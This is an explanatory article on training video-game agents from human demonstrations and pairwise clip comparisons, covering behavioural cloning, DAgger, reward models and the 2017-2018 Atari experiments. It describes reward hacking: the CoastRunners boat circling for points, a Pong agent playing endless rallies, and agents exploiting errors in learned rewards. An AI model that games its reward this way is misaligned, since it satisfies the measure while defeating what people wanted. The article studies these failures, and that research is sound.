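# Training game agents from players' demonstrations and pairwise preferences

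## How a person's play or judgement becomes a training signal

Learning from human feedback is a family of machine-learning methods in which people show a program what to do, or judge what it has done, instead of writing a scoring rule for it. In video games it takes two main forms. In one, a person plays the game and the program learns to imitate the recording. In the other, the program plays, and a person watches two short videos of its play and picks the better one. Researchers use these methods because much of what players want from a computer-controlled character, such as driving in a certain style or making a pretty waterfall, has no score that a program could maximise.

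The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives an observation, such as the current screen image, and outputs an action, such as a button press or mouse movement. Its policy, now usually a neural network, is the rule that maps observations to actions. Many policies assign a probability to each available action. With a wall ahead, for example, a policy might assign 0.7 to steering left, 0.2 to steering right and 0.1 to going straight. A trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions in a stretch of play.

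A reward is a number that the agent receives at a step of play, typically from the game's score. In reinforcement learning, the agent plays by trial and error, and the training procedure adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that a person still has to specify the task, and that a reward function is one way to do so.

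*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by OpenAI's Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how the score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners specified the wrong task. Players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing and trained an agent on it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

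Behaviour that scores highly on the given reward but is not what people wanted is called reward hacking, or specification gaming. A designer could probably have fixed this score by awarding points for progress round the course. For other goals, nobody knows how to write the score. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest built around such tasks in the building game Minecraft. One was to make a scenic waterfall. A program can check whether water is flowing, but "scenic" is hard to put into code. Style of play raises a similar difficulty. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), reinforcement learning with enough computing power can produce agents that play better than any human, but they often play markedly differently from people, and extracting the reward from each game takes extra engineering.

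Clark and Amodei suggested that demonstrations might have prevented the circling, since nearly everyone would try to complete the course and an agent trained to imitate them would do the same. They also thought a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been enough. They proposed these ideas as directions for research and did not test them on the boat.

### Learning from demonstrations

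A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, together with the action the player took at each step. Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to learn from one. As Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, explains, it breaks the recordings up into separate pairs, each with a situation s and the action a that the player chose there, and trains the policy to predict the action from the situation. Where the player chooses among a fixed set of actions, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) for one pair is

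loss = −ln π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives the player's action. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 2.30 when it is 0.1. Training changes the network in small steps that lower the average loss over the recorded pairs. For continuous controls, such as the angle of a joystick, the usual loss is the squared distance between the player's action and the predicted one.

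An agent trained by cloning doesn't have to play the game during training, which saves computation but gives it no practice in dealing with its own mistakes. If a cloned agent has a 1% chance of a slip at each step, regardless of what happened before, its chance of getting through 300 steps without a slip is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. At ten decisions a second, 300 steps are half a minute of play.

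Even a mistake that does little harm by itself can take the agent somewhere the demonstrator rarely went, such as the outer edge of a track, where the recordings contain few examples of what to do. The agent is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further away. This process is called compounding error. It is caused by covariate shift, the mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets when it plays.

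*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse an imitating policy can do than its demonstrator. If a wrong step adds at most 1 to the loss, and the policy makes mistakes with probability ε in the situations that the demonstrator visits, its total loss over T steps can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. The bound grows with the square of T because the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can spoil all the steps that remain. With a 1% chance of a mistake at each of 300 steps, an agent that never recovers from its first mistake spends about 206 steps in error on average, compared with 3 for an agent that recovers at once from every mistake.

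More recordings of good play do not necessarily improve an agent that learns to imitate them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, had a person steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off at any point. A simple controller learned to predict the person's steering from a shrunken image of the screen. Training it on more of the person's laps did not reduce its falls per lap, because most of the laps were very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program provided the demonstrations, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings never showed how to get away from an obstacle directly in front of Mario.

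*KlaskTron-IL* (2026) gives a recent example from a physical board game. An agent cloned from 80,000 time steps of human play could track the ball, but its peg drifted to the walls of the board, unlike the human players' pegs. The experimenters then trained agents on artificially generated play, using from 80,000 to 5 million steps. The largest set produced a visibly better imitator, with more ball contact and quicker reactions, but average results stayed flat, slightly below the expert's (by about 0.015 goals per episode).

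Compounding error is hard to prove as the cause of a cloned agent's failures. In *Cortex*, Malyshau (2026) cloned a policy from about 475 hours of recordings of people playing the shooter Quake. In 40 two-minute attempts, the agent always got through the opening of the first level, judging by its position, but never completed the level. It repeatedly fixed on nearby walls and water. The human recordings include recoveries from similar-looking places, but the players sometimes disagreed about which way to turn. Malyshau therefore says only that the failures are consistent with covariate shift. Several changes in the same experiments made the policy better at predicting human actions in recordings it had not trained on, but did not consistently improve its play. Many of those tests had only four episodes, but they suggest that a cloned agent should not be judged by its loss alone.

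The standard remedy is to collect corrections in the situations that the agent itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell called their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It proceeds in rounds:

1. A person plays, and behavioural cloning produces a first policy.
2. The agent plays with that policy. For each situation it reaches, the person gives the action they would have taken there.
3. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, a new policy learns from the whole collection, and the procedure returns to step 2.

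In Super Tux Kart, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did. In the Mario experiment, the agent also learned to free itself when stuck against an obstacle, because its training data now included the actions the planner chose when the agent had been close to obstacles in earlier rounds.

In theory, DAgger replaces plain cloning's T²ε bound with roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the agent itself visits and u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In a racing game that puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, u should be small. Where a single mistake ruins everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. The demonstrator also has to stay available throughout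 training and give the right action for situations the agent has steered into. Malyshau proposes a less demanding form for Quake, in which a person takes over only when the agent is in trouble at a wall, in a corner, in water or after a fight, and the policy then trains only on the stretches the person played.

Researchers dispute how far DAgger improves on cloning in principle. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above, whereas the older theory counts wrong actions. The analysis assumed a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a single policy network, used at every time step, that can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Under those conditions the clone's shortfall grows only in proportion to T, and no interactive method can improve on that without further assumptions. In the paper's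 tests on the Atari game Beam Rider and a simulated walking robot, the clone's shortfall did not grow as episodes got longer, when measured on a scale that did not depend on episode length.

These findings apply only partly to human players. The demonstrators in the tests were trained agents. People vary what they do, and by the same analysis, this makes growth with the square of T unavoidable unless mistakes are easy to recover from. A network that sees only a few recent frames may also be unable to reproduce the play of someone who remembers the whole level. Foster and colleagues accept that in practice cloning is probably unstable and interaction probably helps, and they attribute the disagreement to theoretical assumptions that are too coarse.

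Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to estimate a reward under which the demonstrator's actions score highest, then trains a policy on that reward by reinforcement learning. The agent plays the game during training, so it experiences the results of its own mistakes. However, most of these methods must solve a full reinforcement-learning problem each time they revise the reward, which takes a lot of computation.

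### Learning from comparisons

The second signal also produces a reward, but from a person's judgement of the agent's own play. The person, called an annotator, watches two clips, each a short video of part of a trajectory, and chooses the better one. This choice is a pairwise preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), whose agents learned Atari games this way, describes three processes that run side by side. The agent plays and produces trajectories, an annotator compares pairs of clips from them, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from the answers to give a number to each moment of play. The agent trains by reinforcement learning to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can.

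An annotator who compares never has to decide whether a clip deserves a six or a seven out of ten. The reward model nevertheless has to produce numbers, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, supplies the link. Add up the rewards that the reward model gives to all the moments of clip A and call the sum R(A), and do the same for clip B. The probability that the annotator prefers A is then

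P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Chess ratings work on the same principle: the gap between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other. Taking a plain sum amounts to assuming that the annotator does not mind when in the clip something happens.

The reward model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single comparison is

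loss = −μ(A) ln P(A preferred to B) − μ(B) ln P(B preferred to A)

If the annotator chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. If the annotator called the clips equally good, both are 0.5. Pairs the annotator could not compare are excluded from the data.

Suppose the reward model gives the three moments of clip A the values 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and those of clip B the values 1, 0 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1. The formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers A is 0.73, which leaves 0.27 for B. If the annotator prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the annotator prefers B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

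If the annotator agrees with the reward model's prediction, training pushes the two sums further apart, and if the annotator disagrees, it pushes them closer together. The size of the gradient on each sum is one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's answer. That is 0.27 for agreement and 0.73 for disagreement, so the unexpected answer has almost three times the effect. The annotator does not say which moment in a clip decided their choice, and the gradient on the predicted reward is the same for every moment in that clip. The reward model therefore needs many comparisons to learn which kinds of moment the preferred clips have in common.

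People also sometimes press the wrong button, even when one clip is clearly better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that an answer is random, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.73 to 0.71. More importantly, this assumption keeps the probability of any answer from falling below 0.05, so one mistaken answer about two very unequal clips cannot produce a very large loss.

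Comparisons of this kind determine only differences in reward. If the sums in the example were 102 and 101 instead of 2 and 1, every term of the fraction would gain a factor of exp(100), which would cancel and leave the probability at 0.73. For clips of equal length, adding the same constant to the reward of every moment therefore changes no prediction, so the constant cannot be determined from any number of answers. A positive reward does not mean that the play was good, and the better of two clips may still be bad. Before the agent trains on the predicted rewards, Christiano and colleagues shift them to an average of zero and scale them to a fixed spread.

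The choice of constant can matter when the agent plays whole games of varying length, because a positive constant at each step favours long games whatever happens in them, and a negative one favours ending the game early. Unlike the constant, the size of the difference between two sums affects the predictions. Sums of 4 and 2 give a probability of 0.88, whereas 2 and 1 gave 0.73, so the fitted differences will be large where annotators nearly always give the same answer and small where they are divided.

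To avoid the expense of collecting people's answers, experimenters often test a method with synthetic labels, which are preferences that a program computes from the game's hidden score. These tests show whether the training procedure can recover a known goal from comparisons, but they show little about how it copes with human judgement. A reward model that has learned from people is only an estimate, and an agent can exploit its errors much as the boat exploited the score. Christiano and colleagues found that this was less of a danger when they kept collecting comparisons during training, using clips of the agent's current behaviour.

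### What each signal asks of the person

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task with the controls the agent will use, while a judge only has to recognise when it is done well. Zhang and colleagues compare the judge to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback. Christiano and colleagues make the same point about bodies that people cannot readily control, such as a robot with many joints and a shape very unlike a human's. An agent that imitates demonstrations faithfully also copies their faults, such as the overshot turns and hesitation that Santana notes in players. A judge can prefer the clip without the hesitation, and so in principle lead the agent to play better than the judge could.

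A demonstration contains far more detail than a comparison. Half a minute of recorded play at ten decisions a second gives 300 examples of what to do, whereas a comparison gives one answer about two whole clips. Comparisons are also of little use until the agent does something worth preferring. An agent that presses buttons at random will hardly ever build a waterfall, and an annotator who compares two of its failures can teach it little about waterfalls. One solution is to train the agent on demonstrations first and fine-tune it on preferences later. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of data or feedback.

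In live scoring, a third signal, a person watches the agent play and marks its actions as good or bad as they happen, without comparing two clips. Using these marks directly as the reward in reinforcement learning would require a person to watch the hundreds or thousands of hours of practice an agent may need. TAMER, an early method by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, instead learned a reward function from the trainer's feedback, though on much simpler tasks than Atari games.

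## Atari games learned from comparisons of short clips

Around 2012 Riad Akrour and colleagues trained agents on comparisons of whole trajectories, in problems small enough for the reward to be a weighted sum of hand-picked features. In June 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to neural networks that took only a game's screen as input. Most later work on learning from preferences with neural networks builds on their experiments.

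The team used seven Atari 2600 games that are common tests for reinforcement learning: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They wanted the agent to learn the goal only from the annotators' answers, so they removed other clues. They covered the score with a black area and hid the speedometer in Enduro and the count of enemy ships in BeamRider. They also stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, because these signals reveal part of the goal.

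### How the training ran

While the agent played, annotators compared clips of its play, and the reward model kept learning from their answers. The agent trained on the predicted reward with A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

Each clip lasted 25 steps of play, or about 1.7 seconds. The annotators, who were contractors, first played the game for five minutes and read a sentence or two on what counts as good play. In Pong, for example, it is good to knock the ball past the opponent's paddle and bad to let it past your own. For each pair of clips, they could choose the left or the right, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The instructions told them to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. Answers took 3 to 5 seconds on average.

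The experimenters chose the clip length based on how long annotators took to answer. With very short clips, annotators spent most of their time working out what was happening. With longer clips, the response time grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the experimenters aimed for the shortest length at which this was true. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per answer but less per frame.

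Training began with 500 comparisons of clips from an untrained agent. The reward model trained on these before the agent started learning, so that the agent would not pick up bad habits from meaningless rewards. The rate of new comparisons then fell to about half its initial level after 5 million frames and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that it reflected the agent's recent behaviour.

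A full run lasted 50 million steps, which would take more than 900 hours to play at normal speed. The clips in 5,500 comparisons contain 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the total steps.

The agent learned from three reward models, together called an ensemble. Each model trained on a different random sample of the answers, and the agent's reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. The ensemble also helped choose which pairs of clips to show the annotator. A program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, used each model to predict which clip the annotator would prefer, and kept the pairs for which the predictions varied most.

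Suppose the three models give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of being preferred. The variance is about 0.11, and the pair is a good candidate because any answer will show that at least one model is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is a poor candidate. The two clips may be equally good. Choosing pairs this way is called query selection by disagreement. Christiano and colleagues described it as a crude approximation, and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be to the agent.

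### Limiting the damage from a wrong answer

The assumed 10% chance of a random answer changes a probability p from the Bradley–Terry formula to

0.9p + 0.05

The 0.05 appears because a random answer is equally likely to pick either clip. The table shows the loss, and the gradient with respect to each clip's summed predicted reward, when an annotator mistakenly presses the key for the clip with the lower predicted reward.

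| Gap between the two sums | Loss, plain formula | Loss, 10% random answers | Gradient, plain formula | Gradient, 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 5.01 | 2.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 2.99 | 1.00 | less than 0.001 |

Under the plain formula, the loss from a surprising answer keeps growing with the gap. With the correction, it cannot exceed −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The correction changes the gradient even more. When the gap is small, a surprising answer counts for nearly as much as before, but when the gap is 10, it has almost no effect. The drawback is that a correct answer also has almost no effect if the reward model has badly misjudged the clips. Other comparisons then have to correct the error.

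### Results on the seven games

The experimenters tested three sources of reward: 5,500 comparisons by people, various numbers of synthetic labels, and the game's true score. The baseline was an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trained on the true score.

Synthetic labels worked best in Pong and BeamRider, where 3,300 of them were enough for the agent to match the baseline or come close. In Seaquest and Q*bert, the agent eventually got near the baseline but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched the baseline but still improved a great deal. It often passed the first level of Space Invaders, and it reached a score of 20 in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels.

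In most of the games, people's answers trained the agent about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 human answers were about as effective as 3,300 synthetic labels, which is 40% fewer. Christiano and colleagues suggest possible reasons: annotators made mistakes, different annotators judged the same run inconsistently, and uneven labeling rates left too many labels concentrated at some stages of the agent's learning. The human result for each game comes from a single run, whereas the other curves average three, so small differences between them may be chance.

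The clearest failure with human labels was Q*bert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of blocks to change their colour. The agent never learned to finish the first level. The team thought this might be because short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge.

In Enduro, a racing game, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true score. The aim is to pass other cars, but an agent driving by trial and error hardly ever does, so it learns little from the score. Synthetic labels have the same weakness because they come from the score. The annotators tended to prefer any clip in which the car was making progress towards passing another, which gave the agent partial credit along the way. Its results were about the same as those of DQN, another reinforcement-learning algorithm.

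These seven tests all used goals that a score already expressed, so that success could be measured. The experimenters also tried a goal in Enduro that the score does not express: staying level with the other cars. The instructions were to avoid both passing cars and being passed, though an empty road was also acceptable. Members of the research team made the comparisons. After about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, the agent drove almost exactly level with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it. At 3 to 5 seconds each, the comparisons would have taken between one and two hours.

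This behaviour has no score, so the evidence is the team's own description and video. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, using 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

### Endless rallies and other tests of the method

To find out which parts of the method mattered, the team removed or changed them one at a time and trained new agents on synthetic labels. In one test, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

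This is a case of reward hacking. The reward model was trained only on comparisons of early play, and it learned to penalize misses but not to reward scoring, possibly because an untrained agent often misses the ball and seldom scores. Once the agent could return every ball, it was in situations that none of the comparisons covered. The full method collects comparisons of the agent's current play throughout training, which would have let an annotator prefer a clip with a winning shot.

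The evidence for choosing questions by disagreement was weaker. In some tasks the agent did better when the program picked them at random. The team also replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip, to test whether comparisons lose information. In the Atari games neither version was consistently better, possibly because the team had reduced every Atari reward to little more than its sign, so the exact totals added less information. On the simulated robots, where the size of rewards varied widely, comparisons worked much better.

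Christiano and colleagues estimated the cost of training one Atari agent. Renting a machine with 16 processors and an Nvidia K80 graphics card for a day cost about $25. Five thousand answers took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Because human labeling already cost about as much as computing, they argued that reducing the number of labels further would bring little benefit. The estimate reflects 2017 prices and small networks, and it leaves out the researchers' time.

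### Choosing the questions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to learn from fewer answers, but mostly on simulated robots. Several recent papers argue that the 2017 method of choosing questions is not very good.

*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this way of choosing questions on agents that learn from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, with only ten comparisons per task. In one test on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, the average normalised score was 57 with questions chosen by disagreement, 58 with random questions and 83 with the paper's own method.

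Yang and colleagues give an example of this weakness in which two actions both lead to a dead end, but the reward models disagree strongly about which is worse. Selection by disagreement would choose this pair for comparison, but the answer is useless because a good agent would take neither action. They therefore train another set of networks to estimate the total future reward from each situation, and ask about the pairs for which those estimates differ most.

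*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by favouring clips that have high predicted reward and on which the reward models are uncertain. Its agent uses a similar rule to decide what to try next, so it seeks out behaviour worth asking about.

In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found that the reward models in an ensemble soon become very similar, so their disagreement is a poor guide to what remains unknown. When they trained several agents, each on its own reward model from an ensemble, the result was almost the same as training one agent on one model. They also note that QPA, which they regard as the leading method, still picks its questions at random from the agent's recent behaviour.

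Their solution is to train three agents that behave differently. One maximises the predicted reward. The other two also receive a bonus when a separate network can identify which agent is playing from the situations it visits. These two get the bonus only while their predicted reward is at least 90% of the first agent's, which stops them from being different merely by playing badly. Comparing clips from different agents should give the annotator a clearer choice.

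To test this, Driss and colleagues used a program that made mistakes only when two clips had similar true scores. At their highest setting, it answered at random whenever the lower score was within 10% of the higher one, so it could choose wrongly between clips scoring 100 and 95 but not between clips scoring 100 and 85. The Atari experiments instead assumed that a mistake was equally likely on any pair. With 100 comparisons on a simulated walking task, Driss and colleagues' agents reached a score of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA. When the program made no mistakes, the two methods performed about equally well.

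Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) also tried to make the questions easier in *SENIOR*. They looked for pairs in which the robot clearly moves in both clips, but in different directions. They combined this with a bonus for exploring situations similar to those in the preferred clips. The best version reached an average success rate of 97% on six robot-arm tasks, while the earlier methods they tested reached between 53% and 70%. On a task of turning a door lock, it needed 250 comparisons to reach a result that took the other methods at least 1,000.

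However, a program gave all the answers by looking up the true reward, so no pair was harder for it than any other. The experiment shows that these questions are useful for training, but not that people find them easier. Performance fell sharply when Ni and colleagues made 10% of the answers wrong, so accuracy matters. They also ran their agents on a real robot arm, but only after training them in simulation.

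*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose which pairs of trajectories to ask about. It describes each pair by how much the two trajectories differ on a list of features. A matrix V records what the questions so far have covered, and the program picks the pair that most increases V's determinant.

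Suppose there are two features, speed and distance from a wall, and most questions so far have been about speed. V might then have 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives a determinant of 10 × 1 = 10. Another pair that differs by one unit of speed would raise the determinant to 11 × 1 = 11. A pair that differs by one unit of distance would raise it to 10 × 2 = 20, so the program chooses that pair.

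The method collects many pairs before annotators compare any of them, so several annotators can work at once. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it performed at least as well as the versions without this selection and needed far fewer comparisons. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as in the work before 2017, but no such features are given when the agent sees a game only as screen images.

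Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, also consider what the person is paying attention to. Their robot works out which features the person has conveyed poorly, then asks about those features and explains what to look for. In simulation, this way of choosing questions beat a standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions.

A game may need more comparisons than a robot task. In the 2017 experiments, 700 were enough for the simulated robots, while the Atari agents received 5,500. Robot agents usually receive exact positions and speeds, whereas an Atari agent has to find the important objects in the image. *OPRIDE* used only ten comparisons, but it also had an existing collection of recorded behaviour. The Atari contractors gave more than 3,000 comparisons for each game in about five hours, so Driss and colleagues may be too pessimistic when they call 2,000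 to 3,000 unrealistic for human annotators.

Yang, Nabail, Driss, Ni, Schlaginhaufen and their colleagues all ran their main tests on simulated tasks with synthetic labels. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also describe an experiment on Atari games with real people. They recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons per game. The total of 750 per game is about a seventh of the number used in 2017.

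## Atari games learned from demonstrations and comparisons together

In November 2018 a team from DeepMind and OpenAI, including three people from the 2017 experiments, added demonstrations to the earlier method. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave two reasons why preferences alone were not enough. The first clips come from random play, which covers so little of most games that comparing the clips teaches the agent little. Comparisons also give the agent only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

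The team estimated that an annotator gives 750 answers an hour. An answer carries one bit of information when the two possible answers are equally likely, and less when it is easy to predict. An hour of recorded play contains 54,000 actions at the agent's rate of 15 steps a second, although many of those are predictable too.

The demonstrations came from an expert game tester, who recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The recordings last from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Q\*bert.

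### The training protocol

Training went through these steps:

1. The agent learns to imitate the tester's recordings.
2. The agent plays, and a program picks pairs of clips from its play at random.
3. An annotator compares up to 500 of these pairs.
4. The reward model trains on the answers.
5. The agent trains on the recordings again, now with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted reward. The annotator compares new clips, and the reward model trains further on all the answers so far. This step repeats 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

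The agent imitates the recordings twice because its learning algorithm needs a reward for every moment in them, and at step 1 the reward model is still untrained and outputs small random numbers. The first round of imitation is still good enough to produce clips worth comparing. The second round uses rewards from the model after it has been trained on those comparisons.

The team kept the clips, the Bradley–Terry formula and the allowance for random answers from 2017, but used a single reward model instead of an ensemble. They had tried choosing questions by how much an ensemble's models disagreed, but this worked no better than choosing at random and slowed training down.

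### Deep Q-learning from demonstrations

The team trained the agent with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD) because the algorithm could first imitate the demonstrations and then improve by trial and error. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) introduced DQfD in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* for agents that receive the game's score.

A DQfD network outputs a value Q(s, a) for each action a in a situation s, estimating the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action and plays well afterwards. The agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. An action's value should equal its immediate reward plus the value of the best action at the next step, with the latter slightly reduced because that reward comes later. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two sides of this equation.

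With only recordings of good play to learn from, Q-learning goes wrong. A careful player never walks off a high ledge, so the recordings contain no evidence that doing so is bad, and an untrained network may happen to give it a high value. Q-learning would then pass this baseless value back to the steps that lead to the ledge. Hester and colleagues prevented this with a large-margin loss:

loss = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

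Here a_E is the action the demonstrator took. The margin m(a) is 0 for that action and positive for every other action. Ibarz and colleagues set the positive value to 1.

Suppose the tester jumped, and the network gives jumping a value of 2.0, going left 1.5 and going right 0.3. The margin adds 1 to each action the tester didn't take, which gives 2.0, 2.5 and 1.3. The loss is the largest of these minus the value of jumping, or 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. Jumping already has the highest value, but the loss reaches zero only when that value exceeds every other action's by at least 1.

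DQfD combines the margin loss with the Q-learning losses because the margin loss does not relate the values at one step to those at the next, and the agent needs consistent values to improve by trial and error. Once the agent starts to play, its experience goes into a store of training examples alongside the demonstrations. New experience eventually overwrites old experience, but the demonstrations stay permanently. The margin loss applies only to the demonstrations, so some imitation continues throughout training.

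Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 Atari games with the true score as the reward. Over the first million steps, it beat a strong Q-learning agent trained without demonstrations in 41 of the games. That agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD surpassed the best demonstration in 14 games.

Ibarz and colleagues trained the agent on the predicted reward instead of the game score. Whenever training reused a stored example, the current reward model recalculated its reward. They also discovered by accident that a slight difference between how they covered the score in the demonstrations and in the agent's own screens reduced the agent's score to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

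### Automatic labels

The demonstrations can also help train the reward model. In some runs, a program paired every clip from the first 500 questions with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration as the better one. Each question contains two clips, so this produced 1,000 extra comparisons without any human labeling.

These labels are correct only if the tester plays better than the agent. That is usually true at the start of training, and the program used only the agent's earliest clips. An individual label can still be wrong, because even a good player has uneventful moments.

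### Results on nine games

The experiments covered six of the seven Atari games tested in 2017. The team left out Space Invaders because there were no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent that explores at random makes little progress.

"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" compared four ways of training: imitation alone, preferences alone, demonstrations with preferences, and demonstrations with preferences and automatic labels. It tested each of the three methods that used preferences at four label counts: 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. Most of the labels were synthetic, and the results are averages over three runs.

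Adding preferences usually improved on imitation, but Ibarz and colleagues count the games in several ways:

- **Eight of nine:** the combined method beat imitation in every game except Private Eye, though in two of the eight it did so only under some conditions.
- **Seven of nine:** this is the count for about 1,000 comparisons. The abstract also gives seven, without a number of comparisons.
- **Six of nine:** in these games the combined method won under every condition, including the smallest number of labels.

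In Private Eye, preferences seriously damaged the agent's play unless the team added automatic labels.

Demonstrations made the most difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Agents trained on preferences alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Points are so rare in these games that often neither clip in a pair contains any, so a program that compares them by score rates them as equal. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve performance significantly.

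In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The tester was a fairly poor driver, averaging 641 points, and the agent beat that score under every condition. With 6,800 labels, it reached about 1,600 points from preferences alone but 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. When the team phased out the margin loss, which trains the agent to imitate the demonstrations, results improved in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed to imitate.

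The table compares average scores. The agent in the third column had demonstrations, 6,800 synthetic labels and automatic labels.

| Game | Tester | Agent with learned reward | DQfD with true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
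| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play in Pong and Enduro, but the human tester was weak at both and never did better than a draw in Pong. The agent's average score in Breakout was also above the tester's best of 79, but results varied widely, depending on whether the agent learned to tunnel through the wall and send the ball behind it. In five of the nine games, the agent scored less than half as much as the tester.

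Training on the learned reward worked better than training on the true score in Pong and Private Eye, even though the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's play. Its worst result was in Seaquest, where the agent never learned to surface its submarine because the extra time it gained for shooting enemies outweighed the small penalty for the end of a game. Bringing divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting, but comparisons convey such differences poorly. An annotator who prefers 11 points to 10 gives the same answer as one who prefers 100 to 10. To learn that 100 is much better than 11, the reward model needs other pairs that connect them.

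Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Making all 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours, so recording demonstrations for an hour or less can save time overall if someone can play the game well.

### Human labels and reward pits

The team also trained agents on answers from contractors, using demonstrations but no automatic labels. BeamRider was the only game where these agents did better than agents trained on synthetic answers. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about equally well in most other games. As in 2017, each result with human answers comes from a single run.

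Between 5% and 10% of the answers were mistakes, whereas the allowance for random answers implies 5%. When the team added errors at this rate to synthetic labels, the errors did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

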